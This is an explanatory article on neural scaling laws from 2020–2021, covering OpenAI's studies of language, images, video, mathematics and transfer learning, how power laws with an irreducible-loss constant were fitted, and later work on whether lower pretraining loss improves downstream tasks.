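# Scaling laws for images, video, mathematics and transfer learning, 2020–2021

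## The language-model result that came first

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates how well a neural network predicts to the size of the network, the amount of data it trains on, or the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI published three closely related studies of such laws in 2020 and 2021. The first, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020), covered text. An overlapping team published a study of images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems in October 2020, and one in February 2021 on how much training on ordinary text helps a model later learn computer code.

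These results are relevant to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at nearly all economically valuable work. Some readers extrapolated the scaling law to AGI because it held over many orders of magnitude. Forecasters call an estimate of when AGI will exist a "timeline".

### Predicting the next token

The language models in these experiments all predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and software cuts the text into them beforehand. The model receives the tokens in order and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, which is the most the model could look back over. A model that predicts each item of a sequence from the items before it is called autoregressive. The items can also be the colour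 values of pixels or codes that describe patches of an image, so the same method could later be applied to pictures and video.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, while one that gave all 50,257 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of zero would require complete certainty about every next token, which no model of real text can reach because writers are not fully predictable. The irreducible loss is the part that would remain however large the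 model grew, and the reducible loss is the rest, which shrinks with scale.

The network was a Transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention. At each position, the network computes how much weight to give each earlier position and uses those weights to combine information from them. Recurrent networks, the older approach, instead carry a running summary forward from one token to the next. In their scaling experiments, Kaplan and colleagues also trained a common kind of recurrent network, the LSTM, on the same text. It matched the Transformer on tokens near the start of the context but fell behind on later ones.

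### The law of January 2020

The training text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a net score of at least three. It contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and the team held some back for testing. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on subsets of the text as small as 22 million tokens, and recorded each model's loss on the test portion. Their parameter counts exclude the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors, because the trend was cleaner without them.

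The shape of the network had very little effect on the loss. A Transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The team estimated compute at about six operations per parameter for each training token and measured it in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each.

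Against each of these quantities the loss followed a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For parameters, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss in nats per token and N is the number of parameters. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls. The constant on top depends on how the text is cut into tokens and has no deeper meaning. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = 0.076 × log(8.8 × 10¹³) − 0.076 × log N, the equation of a straight line with a slope of −0.076. On a graph whose axes are both logarithmic, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, the results therefore fall along a line, and anyone with a ruler can extend it.

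If a model grows from one billion parameters to ten billion, the formula multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. The loss therefore falls by about 16%, from 2.38 nats to 1.99. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 11 equally likely tokens and choosing among 7. Another tenfold increase in parameters reduces the remaining loss by another 16%.

The table gives the exponents for all three quantities. The last two columns are arithmetic from the exponents.

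| Quantity that grows | Conditions of the fit | Exponent | Fall in loss for a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Ample data, training to near convergence | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training data | Large model, training stops when test loss stops falling | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | Best-sized model for each budget, ample data, small batches | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

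Each law applies only when the other quantities do not limit performance. If the data stay fixed while the model grows, the loss soon stops improving.

The exponents are small, so even a large increase in scale reduces the loss only modestly. The argument for taking the result seriously was that the trends were regular. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude and the parameter trend over six, with no visible bend at the upper end. A developer could therefore train a series of small, cheap models, fit the line, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

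Kaplan and colleagues also used their fits to work out the optimal model size, the number of parameters that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, and advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) overturned that advice, finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced the discrepancy mainly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and to the small size of their models.

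The team acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why any of these relations held, which made it hard to tell where to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, because it has no term for irreducible loss and so predicts a loss approaching zero, which is impossible for real text. The fits of October 2020 add a constant for irreducible loss, so their exponents describe only the part of the loss above that constant. The team calculated that the compute law and the data law would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point.

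The loss also does not directly measure what a model can do. One cannot infer from a fall from 2.38 to 1.99 nats whether the larger model can summarise a contract or add two numbers. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a smooth fall in loss may hide abrupt changes in ability, just as the smooth growth of an economy does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. They left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on the tasks that people care about.

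### GPT-3 and the forecasts

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave part of the answer four months later in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They presented GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters, and found that the loss continued to follow the power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. GPT-3 could also take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent in GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

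These two findings affected people for different reasons. The curve continued as predicted. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern recalled expecting the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, enough to make still larger models hard to justify, but GPT-3 passed that size with no noticeable change in the trend. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt was also surprising, because no formula for the loss had predicted it. Gwern added that even the standard benchmark scores would not have led anyone to expect the range of things the model could write.

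Together they suggested that developers could get new abilities by spending more on a method they already had. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2020) explained why that shortens timelines. New ideas depend on the size of the research community, while faster hardware is funded by worldwide consumer demand, which is a much stronger force. If compute accounts for more of the progress, progress comes sooner. Irpan moved his date for a 10% chance of AGI from 2045 to 2035, though he did so before people began trying out GPT-3, and partly for other reasons, such as better research tools.

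The same evidence also gave reasons for caution. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 still struggled with some tasks, including some tests of whether one sentence follows from another and some of reading comprehension. Training it had also taken about 3,640 petaflop-days of compute, within a factor of three of the point at which the January scaling laws were predicted to contradict each other, and nobody could tell from the curve alone how much further the trend would continue.

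### A fact about text, or about large networks?

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on text that differed from the training set, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on this text was slightly higher than on the training distribution, by a nearly constant amount, and fell in parallel with it. This showed that the trend was not specific to pages popular on Reddit, but because all the data was text, the trend could still have depended on language. The team wrote that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of natural language and which were universal, and they named images, audio and video as the obvious places to look.

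There were good reasons both to expect the language result to extend to other kinds of data and to doubt that it would. People write text to communicate, and it already records a great deal of human reasoning, so much of the abstraction has been done before a network learns to predict it. Pixels lack this advantage, and much of what is hard to predict in a photograph is fine texture that carries little meaning. The curve for images might therefore have flattened early or followed some other shape. On the other hand, the language result depended little on the network's shape, which suggested that it might be general. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without regard to most details of its molecules. OpenAI had already built passable Transformer models of images and music, too. In August 2020 Irpan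 took these as evidence that one architecture could cope with very different kinds of data, even though specialised designs still beat it.

The answer affects AGI timelines. If the law holds only for text, forecasters can extrapolate it only to what a system can learn from written material, and only while there is enough of that material. AGI as defined above has to do more than learn from text, since economically valuable work includes seeing, following events over time and solving problems that nobody has written up. If the law holds for large networks trained on any data, forecasters have some reason to expect the same steady improvement in those areas too.

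In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on images, video, images paired with text, and computer-generated mathematics problems, changing little except settings such as width, depth and learning rate. They reported that a power law plus a constant fitted the loss in every domain. They also asked whether a lower loss led to better performance on downstream tasks, which are the tasks a model is tested on or used for after it has learned to predict.

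*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, February 2021) addressed a different weakness in the argument from scale. Many tasks have no large dataset, and a power law in the amount of data helps little with them. The usual remedy is to pretrain a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it on a small one for the task of interest. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained models on text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data. Their measure, effective data transferred, is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss when trained from scratch. They found that it also followed a power law, in model size and in the amount of fine-tuning data, as long as the fine-tuning data were scarce.

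Neither paper is an independent check on the work of January 2020. Jared Kaplan, Tom Henighan and Sam McCandlish co-wrote all three papers, which used the same architecture and some of the same methods, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. Someone who had seen GPT-3 in May 2020, and who already suspected that scaling was a general property of large networks, would have expected something like the October curves and had little reason to change a forecast because of them. Someone who thought text was special could have learned much more from the same curves. How much the two papers add to the evidence for earlier AGI therefore depends on how likely a different outcome was beforehand, and on whether they connected the loss to abilities any better than the language result had.

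## The 2020 experiments and the law fitted to them

Henighan and colleagues tested whether the January law held only for text by turning each kind of data into a sequence of tokens and comparing how the loss fell as their models grew. For language, they used existing results from Kaplan and colleagues and the GPT-3 team instead of training new models.

### Pictures, video and mathematics as tokens

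A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue. The team read the grid row by row and made every number a token, so a picture of R × R pixels becomes 3R² tokens: 192 for 8 × 8 pixels, 768 for 16 × 16 and 3,072 for 32 × 32. The team shrank about 100 million web images to these sizes. Even a 256 × 256 picture would have taken 196,608 tokens, almost 200 times the context that Kaplan and colleagues had used for text.

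The team compressed pictures of 64 × 64 pixels before modelling them. A separate network, a VQ-VAE, learned a codebook of small visual patterns and described each picture as a grid of entries from it. One version produced 256 codes per picture and another 1,024, compared with 12,288 raw colour values. The Transformer then learned to predict the codes. Its loss measures only how well it predicts them, so fine detail that the compression discards does not affect the loss.

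The video data consisted of about 700,000 web videos totaling about 100 hours, an average of half a second each. The team shrank each frame to 64 × 64 pixels, encoded it as 256 codes, and joined 16 consecutive frames into a sequence of 4,096 tokens.

The mathematics problems came from a program that generates questions in algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and a few other subjects. Each character was a token, and the team fitted several problems into each 512-character context. They calculated the loss only on the characters in the answers. In the main experiments, the program generated new problems throughout training, so the models never ran out of data. Other models were trained on captioned pictures, with 128 text tokens joined to the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 picture.

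The amount of data available differed greatly between domains. Every model trained for at least 250,000 updates, and the picture and video models used 128 pictures or clips per update, so their shortest runs used 32 million pictures or clips. That was about a third of the picture collection, but enough to go through the video collection about 46 times if each video supplied one clip.

### What stayed constant

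The image, video and mathematics models came from one family of seven sizes. The smallest had about 12,000 parameters in 4 layers, each representing a token with 32 numbers. Each step up doubled both the number of layers and their width, multiplying the parameters by eight, so the largest model had 256 layers and 3.2 billion parameters. The team did not train the largest size in every domain. They counted parameters as in the January study.

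The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was very similar for models of the same size regardless of the data. It rose over the first 3,000 updates and then fell steadily to a tenth of its maximum. Henighan and colleagues describe the models in these three domains as essentially identical except for context length.

There were some exceptions. The picture and video models used sparse attention, in which each position draws on only some of the earlier positions, because full attention over thousands of tokens takes a lot of computation. The mathematics models used full attention and weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters from growing large. The language models were much wider for their depth, because the best ratio of width to depth is roughly ten times as high for text as for pictures, so the comparison with language is looser than the comparisons among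 the other domains.

### A power law with a floor

The formula that the team fitted in every new domain is

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

where x is the quantity that grows, usually the number of parameters or the compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss and the second term is the reducible loss, with x₀ setting its size and α its rate of decline. With L∞ equal to zero, the formula becomes the January law for language.

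To fit the formula to compute, Henighan and colleagues recorded each model's test loss throughout training and estimated the compute used at each point with the same rule as in the language study. A small model improves early and then levels off, while a larger one needs more compute before it improves much but reaches a lower loss. When the curves for all model sizes are drawn on one graph, their shared lower edge is the compute frontier, the lowest loss that any model reached for a given amount of compute. The team fitted the formula to this frontier and required the fitted curve to lie below it.

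For 8 × 8 pictures, with compute C in petaflop-days, the result was

L(C) = 3.13 + (1.8 × 10⁻⁸ / C)^0.19

The formula gives a reducible loss of 0.126 nats per token at a thousandth of a petaflop-day and 0.034 at one petaflop-day, so a thousandfold increase in compute removes 73% of the reducible loss. The total loss falls only about 3%, from 3.26 to 3.16, and its curve would look almost flat on an ordinary graph. With the constant subtracted, the remaining loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. The team reported that such lines stayed straight even where the reducible loss was a small fraction of the total.

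The team also evaluated all the 32 × 32 models on a thousand random test pictures, one by one, because an average over millions of pictures could look smooth even if the loss on individual pictures varied erratically. For essentially every picture, the loss also followed a power law plus a constant. The same form held on ImageNet, a different collection of pictures from the one used in training.

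The fits have several weaknesses. Models with around 10,000 parameters did worse than the trend on video and on the larger pictures. Henighan and colleagues suspected that networks this small have trouble keeping track of 3,000 or 4,000 positions. The largest models had not fully converged, which mainly affects the fits to model size, since those are meant to describe fully trained models. The team therefore relied more on the compute fits to estimate the irreducible loss. They also left out Kaplan and colleagues' correction for compute wasted on overly large batches early in training, though they expected the effect to be small for large models.

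A loss read from the middle of a run also tends to be worse than the final loss of a shorter run planned for the same compute, because the learning rate is still high at that point. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticised the 2020 image experiments for this in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*. They trained 105 models on raw pixels at 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64, choosing the length of each run to fit a fixed compute budget. They disagreed with the earlier team about how large a model to train, but also found that scaling on raw pixels was predictable.

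### Different exponents

The table gives the compute fits. The last column is arithmetic from the exponents.

| Data | Tokens per example | Fitted constant, nats per token | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Pictures, 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Pictures, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
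| Pictures, 64 × 64 pixels, coarse codes | 256 | 4.09 | 0.11 | 550 times |
| Pictures, 64 × 64 pixels, fine codes | 1,024 | 3.17 | 0.12 | 320 times |
| Video | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 140 times |
| Mathematics, tested on harder problems than in training | 512-character context | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59 times |
| Language | 2,048-token context | none fitted | 0.048 | not comparable |

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. This factor is about 38 for 8 × 8 pictures, where 1/α is 5.26, and 1,024 for 32 × 32 pictures, where 1/α is 10. The constants cannot be ranked in the same way, because a token is a colour value in one row, a code for a patch in another and a character in a third.

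The law had the same form across domains, but performance improved at different rates. A developer who knew only that video obeys a power law plus a constant would still have had to train a series of small video models to measure the exponent before working out how much compute a better model would need.

Among the raw pictures, improvement was slower at higher resolutions, but resolution cannot be the only influence. The captioned pictures were also 32 × 32 pixels but came from a different collection, and the picture part of the loss had an exponent of 0.15 or 0.16, depending on whether the models predicted pictures from text or text from pictures.

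The shared form may also come from the loss function itself, whether the data are text or images. Cho (2020) suggested this in *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, which replied to the study within weeks, but warned that the derivation probably contained a mistake. Cho considered someone who estimates how often a biased coin lands heads. The more tosses they have already seen, the less each new one improves the loss. Even if the idea is right, it doesn't explain why the loss falls so slowly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, calculate that when a learner just counts how often each token follows another, the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, which is an exponent of 1. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.095 for language models, though without a constant in the fit.

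### Why the language exponent looks so small

The exponent for language, 0.048, is less than half the smallest of the others. Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss for language, while in the other domains the exponent describes only the part of the loss above the constant, so the lower figure does not show that language models improve unusually slowly.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the whole loss at any point equals

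α × (L − L∞) / L

which is the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible. For 8 × 8 pictures that share is only about 1% at one petaflop-day. A straight line drawn through the whole loss between a thousandth of a petaflop-day and one petaflop-day would have an exponent of about 0.004. Measured in the same way as language, then, these pictures would come out more than ten times slower than language instead of four times faster.

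The team left the constant out because they could not meaningfully estimate the irreducible loss of text, even with the results of the largest GPT-3 models. The curve had not yet bent enough for them to tell where it would level off.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper, did include a constant in its fit for language models. Barkeshli and colleagues reanalysed its data and got compute exponents of 0.16 and 0.18 by two different methods. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published results and finds that nearly all studies without a constant report an exponent of about 0.05, whereas the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.15 applies to the reducible loss alone. On this measure, language falls within the range that Henighan and colleagues found for images, video and mathematics.

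The constant accounts for only part of the difference. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* also attributes some of it to the differences in counting and scale that led to the conflicting advice on model size. To isolate the constant's effect, Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six published language models from the Pythia series, this time against model size. Leaving the constant out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit's error almost ten times larger. They expected the same effect on the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language and model size.

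Estimates of the irreducible loss of text are still extrapolations. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte, but the lowest loss any of its reference models reached is 0.638. Since nobody has observed the lower figure, the paper repeats its calculations with 0.638 to see how much the results depend on the choice.

### Entropy and divergence

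Henighan and colleagues used information theory to interpret the two terms of the formula. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who predicts each toss with the right probabilities has an average loss of 0.611 nats. This is the coin's entropy, the unpredictability that no amount of knowledge can remove. Someone who believes the coin is fair has an average loss of 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.082 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. It is zero only when the predicted probabilities are right.

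Cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence between the data and the model. This is a mathematical identity that holds for any model and any data. The team proposed that the fitted constant L∞ estimates the entropy and that the power-law term estimates the divergence.

If so, extrapolating a curve shows how much a model has left to learn. For 8 × 8 pictures the constant is 602 nats per picture, or about 870 bits, compared with 1,536 bits for the raw colour values. The best possible compression would then save a little over 40% of the space. Models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of this limit, so the team called them nearly perfect models of pictures this small.

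This interpretation assumes that with unlimited data, and then unlimited model size and compute, a Transformer would match the true distribution exactly. If Transformers of any size missed some regularity in photographs, the loss would level off above the entropy, and the fitted constant would include the excess as if it were noise. Later studies applied the interpretation to other kinds of model. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) treats its constant as the entropy of the training data, and *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) makes the same assumption about infinitely large models.

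The team checked their interpretation by estimating the constant a second time, from how the loss fell as the amount of training data grew. This gave 599 nats for 8 × 8 pictures, close to the 602 from compute. For 16 × 16 pictures, the two estimates were 2,013 and 2,023. The estimates agree to within 1%, which supports the interpretation, but both come from the same kind of model, so a regularity that all Transformers miss could raise both.

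The mathematics results fit the interpretation less well. The team pointed out that the entropy should be zero, because each question determines its correct answer. But the fitted constant was 0.14 nats per token in the compute fit and 0.28 in the fit to model size. The difficulty of the test problems could explain this, since they were harder than the training problems and a model could have learned the training problems perfectly and still failed some of them. The team also warned that weight decay might have distorted the compute trend. Even so, a nonzero constant in the fit does not prove that the data are random.

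OpenAI researchers found a similar case in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), where they trained networks to compress and reconstruct the internal signals of a language model. A large enough network can do this perfectly, so they expected to need no constant, but the formula fitted substantially worse without one. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), one formula fitted to models of computer code implied a substantial irreducible loss, and another implied almost none. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of irreducible loss as one of the main sources of uncertainty in extrapolating its fits.

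### Extrapolating to one nat per picture

The team used the fits to estimate how much compute a nearly perfect image model would need, defining "nearly perfect" as a reducible loss of one nat per image. Such a model gives a typical image a little over a third of the probability that a perfect model would. That is very close, given that the probability is the product of hundreds or thousands of separate predictions.

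They reported 1.9 × 10³ petaflop-days for 8 × 8 images, 1.7 × 10¹⁰ for 16 × 16 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ for 32 × 32. The first figure is probably an error, because the exponent and constants they published for 8 × 8 images give 1.9 × 10⁴. The other two agree with the published fits. Reaching the 16 × 16 target would take as much compute as training GPT-3 nearly five million times, and the 32 × 32 target is far out of reach.

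These numbers are best taken as a sign of how steeply the required compute rises with resolution, and the team suggested that the rise might even be exponential. They are fragile as forecasts. The 32 × 32 curve is at about 440 nats per picture at one petaflop-day, so the extrapolation covers 26 further orders of magnitude. If the exponent were 0.11 instead of 0.10 and the curve still passed through the same point, the compute estimate would fall by a factor of about 250. The target is also smaller than the uncertainty in the constant, since the two estimates of it differ by 3 nats for the smallest pictures and by 10 for the next size up.

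Henighan and colleagues did not expect anyone to need such a model. Practical uses of images do not require the exact probability of every pixel. The size of the remaining divergence therefore does not determine whether a model is useful.

### Video

The video results fitted the same formula. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.14 in compute and 0.24 in model size. The estimated irreducible loss was 0.95 nats per token in the compute fit and 1.01 in the model-size fit.

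The team also measured the loss on each video frame. The first frame was much harder to predict than the rest because the model had no earlier frame to draw on. Over the following frames, the loss fell as a power law plus a constant in the frame's position, much as the loss in text falls for tokens later in the context. Still images did not show this pattern, and their loss was highest at the first pixels and near the centre. The pattern therefore depends on data with a natural order in time, whereas the loss improved with model size and compute in every domain the team tried.

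For the last of the 16 frames, the team estimated that a reducible loss of a few nats would take around 10¹³ parameters and 10⁴ petaflop-days. That target is much easier to reach than the one for 32 × 32 pictures, partly because the model predicts compressed codes and can use the 15 earlier frames. But the estimate depends on having ample video of the same kind. At one clip per video, the whole collection held about 2.9 billion tokens, so a model of the projected size would have more than 3,000 parameters per token. It could memorise the clips long before it learned what makes video predictable in general.

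The video results are also consistent with more than one formula. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) took the data points from the team's published graph, fitted a more flexible formula whose exponent can change along the curve, and extrapolated the loss accurately.

Later experiments on driving gave the original formula a better test by using it to predict the loss of a model outside the fit. *GAIA-1* (2023) trained Transformers to predict tokens of driving video and fitted a power law plus a constant to models with between 0.65 million and 650 million parameters. The fit accurately predicted the loss of the full model from runs that each used less than a twentieth of its compute. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses the same form to plan a driving-video model with nine billion parameters, but that model does not generate video by next-token prediction.

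A power law plus a constant did less well on robotics data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change. It fitted four candidate formulas to models of up to two billion parameters and used them to predict the error of models with four and eight billion. A curve whose exponent changes with compute came closest, and the power law plus a constant missed by two to three times as much on both datasets. The loss measured error in predicted features, not cross-entropy, so the result does not contradict the 2020 fits. But it shows that for a new kind of model, even the form of the curve has to be tested on models larger than those used to fit it.

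## What a lower prediction loss was worth for images and video

Predicting a model's loss is only useful if models with a lower loss can do more. GPT-3 had provided some evidence of this for text. Henighan and colleagues tested this for pictures by retraining their image models to name the object in a photograph.

### From predicting pixels to naming objects

The test used a 32 × 32 pixel version of ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Henighan and colleagues started with the models that had learned to predict 32 × 32 pictures one colour value at a time. They replaced the final layer, which gives the probabilities for the next token, with a single new layer that picks a category. The new layer took as input the average of the network's internal signals over all the pixels. They then fine-tuned the whole network on the labelled pictures. For comparison, they also trained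 networks of the same design from random starting values on the same labelled pictures.

Pretraining made almost no difference to small models but helped large ones a great deal. Larger pretrained models learned the categories faster and made fewer mistakes in the end. Networks without pretraining overfitted, memorising accidental features of the training pictures that did not carry over to new ones. The pretrained models' classification loss and error rate both followed a power law in model size, and the team saw no clear irreducible loss in the range they tested.

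The pretraining loss was already flattening at about 10⁷ parameters, while classification kept improving along its power law well past that size. The team's fit for 32 × 32 pictures is L(N) = 2.20 + (63 / N)^0.13, so going from 6.3 million to 403 million parameters lowers the loss by only 4%, from 2.42 to 2.33 nats per token. Henighan and colleagues concluded that a lot of the meaningful information in a picture must lie in the "last few bits" of the loss.

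This is plausible because a small part of the improvement could contain everything a classifier needs. Each picture has 3,072 tokens, so a 4% fall in the loss comes to about 290 nats per picture, while picking one of 1,000 categories takes at most 6.9 nats. But "few" is imprecise, since by the same formula the model with 403 million parameters was still about 400 nats per picture above the fitted constant. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a pixel model is close to perfect.

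The team also compared the loss of a model with 100,000 parameters and one with 400 million on individual pictures. The loss improved most on pictures that were mostly colourful, complex scenes with people or crowds, and least on black-and-white pictures and plain backgrounds. Given only the top half of a picture, larger models filled in a more photorealistic bottom half. This fits the idea that larger models learn more about what is in a picture, although a crowded scene also has more fine texture to predict.

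Henighan and colleagues offered a second explanation, that pretraining acts as a regulariser, meaning that it keeps the network from memorising its training set. A large network would then already have the capacity to classify well, and pretraining would only give it a better starting point for learning general rules from a limited number of labels. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a model of constant size. If the useful information is in the last bits, the classifier should keep improving as longer pretraining lowers the pixel loss. If pretraining is mainly a regulariser, most of the benefit could come early. Comparing models of different sizes cannot separate the two explanations, because the larger models had both more parameters and a lower pretraining loss.

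Under either explanation, a flattening loss curve is a poor reason to stop making models larger. The team also argued that scaling laws for pretraining imply better downstream performance in general, but their evidence for images came from a single task with very small pictures.

### How much a caption reveals about a picture

Henighan and colleagues also used models of captioned pictures to examine the content of the loss. They trained one set of models to predict a picture from its caption and another to predict a caption from its picture. They then measured the mutual information between picture and caption, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the first set, they took the loss on a picture after a blank caption and subtracted the loss on the same picture after its real caption.

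A model that has never seen a blank caption may do badly on one because it is unfamiliar, which would make the real caption look more informative than it is. The team therefore fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on an even mixture of examples with and without captions before measuring how informative the captions were. Without this step, the estimates were about twice as high. Training from scratch with 5% blank captions gave very similar results.

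The largest models, with somewhat under a billion parameters, got about 8 nats of information about a picture from an average caption. A gain of 8 nats makes the real picture about 3,000 times more probable. But the team estimated from its fits that the loss for a whole picture was about 6,600 nats, so the caption accounted for just over 0.1 percent of it. Some captions had little to do with their pictures, which lowers the figure, but it still suggests that what a person would write about a photograph is a very small part of what a pixel model has to predict.

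The team used the same 8 nats to work out how many words a picture is worth. Their best caption models had an average loss of about 3.4 nats per word, so a 32 × 32 picture was worth two or three words. The figure is rough because they also reported much larger mutual information for models that went from text to picture than for those that went from picture to text. They suspected that it takes much more processing to extract meaning from pixels than from words.

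Mutual information grew only with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added the same number of nats. The largest text-to-picture models used about 10% of the information in a caption. Henighan and colleagues estimated that reaching 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters, a gain of roughly three percentage points for each tenfold increase. They considered 20% far out of reach for models that predict captions from pictures.

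They could not derive the logarithmic growth for captioned pictures, but derived an approximate version for text, measuring how much the first half of a passage reveals about the second. A power law with a very small exponent looks almost like a logarithm over a limited range, so the slow growth follows from the slow fall in the loss. This growth cannot continue forever, because a model cannot use more information than the caption contains.

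### Where better pretraining stopped helping

A year later, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021), Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues at Google Research used far more data to examine the link between pretraining and downstream tasks. They collected results from more than 4,800 experiments on image models with ten million to ten billion parameters. The models included 2,974 Vision Transformers, which apply the Transformer to patches of a picture, and 1,593 MLP-Mixers and 249 ResNets, two designs without attention. Other researchers had trained most of the models for their own purposes.

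These models had been pretrained to label pictures, using either 303 million pictures in 18,000 categories or 14 million in 21,000. Abnar and colleagues tested them on more than 20 other recognition tasks. In most tests, they left the pretrained network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal signals, using between 1 and 25 examples per category.

They related the two error rates with the formula

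E_task = k × (E_pre)^α + E₀

where E_pre is the share of pictures a model gets wrong on its pretraining task, E_task is the share it gets wrong on the new one, and k and α are fitted constants. The formula has the same shape as the law of October 2020, with pretraining error taking the place of model size or compute. E₀ is the error that would remain on the new task if the model made no mistakes at all on the old one. If E₀ were 0.2, for example, even perfect pretraining would leave a fifth of the answers wrong.

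For many tasks E₀ was well above zero, so performance levelled off while pretraining accuracy was still rising. Several tasks reached their ceilings within the range of models studied, though some ceilings are extrapolations. Unclear or mistaken labels in the new task cannot fully explain these ceilings, because they shifted when Abnar and colleagues changed the pretraining dataset or the number of examples.

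Two of the tasks that levelled off early were recognising types of land use from above and classifying images of colorectal tissue. Early layers of a network tend to detect simple features that many tasks share, while later layers make finer distinctions that suit the pretraining labels. For the tissue images, a classifier worked better attached to the fifth or sixth layer than near the end, evidently because the last layers had learned distinctions that did not help with tissue. On ImageNet, which resembles the pretraining task, later layers gave better results.

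Abnar and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with four model sizes, between 2% and 100% of the pretraining pictures, and three lengths of training. All the results fell on the same curve relating pretraining accuracy to accuracy on the new task, so scale seemed to help the new task only by improving pretraining accuracy. Henighan and colleagues had similarly found that a model's loss on ImageNet pictures depended on how well it predicted its own training collection, and that model size made no further difference. But Abnar and colleagues also found training settings for the final layer that lowered pretraining accuracy and raised downstream accuracy, so a better pretraining score does not guarantee a more useful model.

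These results do not directly contradict the 2020 experiment. The Google models learned from labels, which may lead a network to discard details that a pixel model has to keep, and in most tests the network could not adapt to the new task. But the study weakens the case for generalizing from ImageNet to other downstream tasks. ImageNet was one of the tasks that kept benefiting from better pretraining, so someone who tested only ImageNet could have missed the ceilings on other tasks.

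### Diffusion and a different order of prediction

Diffusion models, rather than models that predict a picture token by token, became the dominant way to generate images. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and refines the whole image over many steps, instead of completing the top left corner before the rest.

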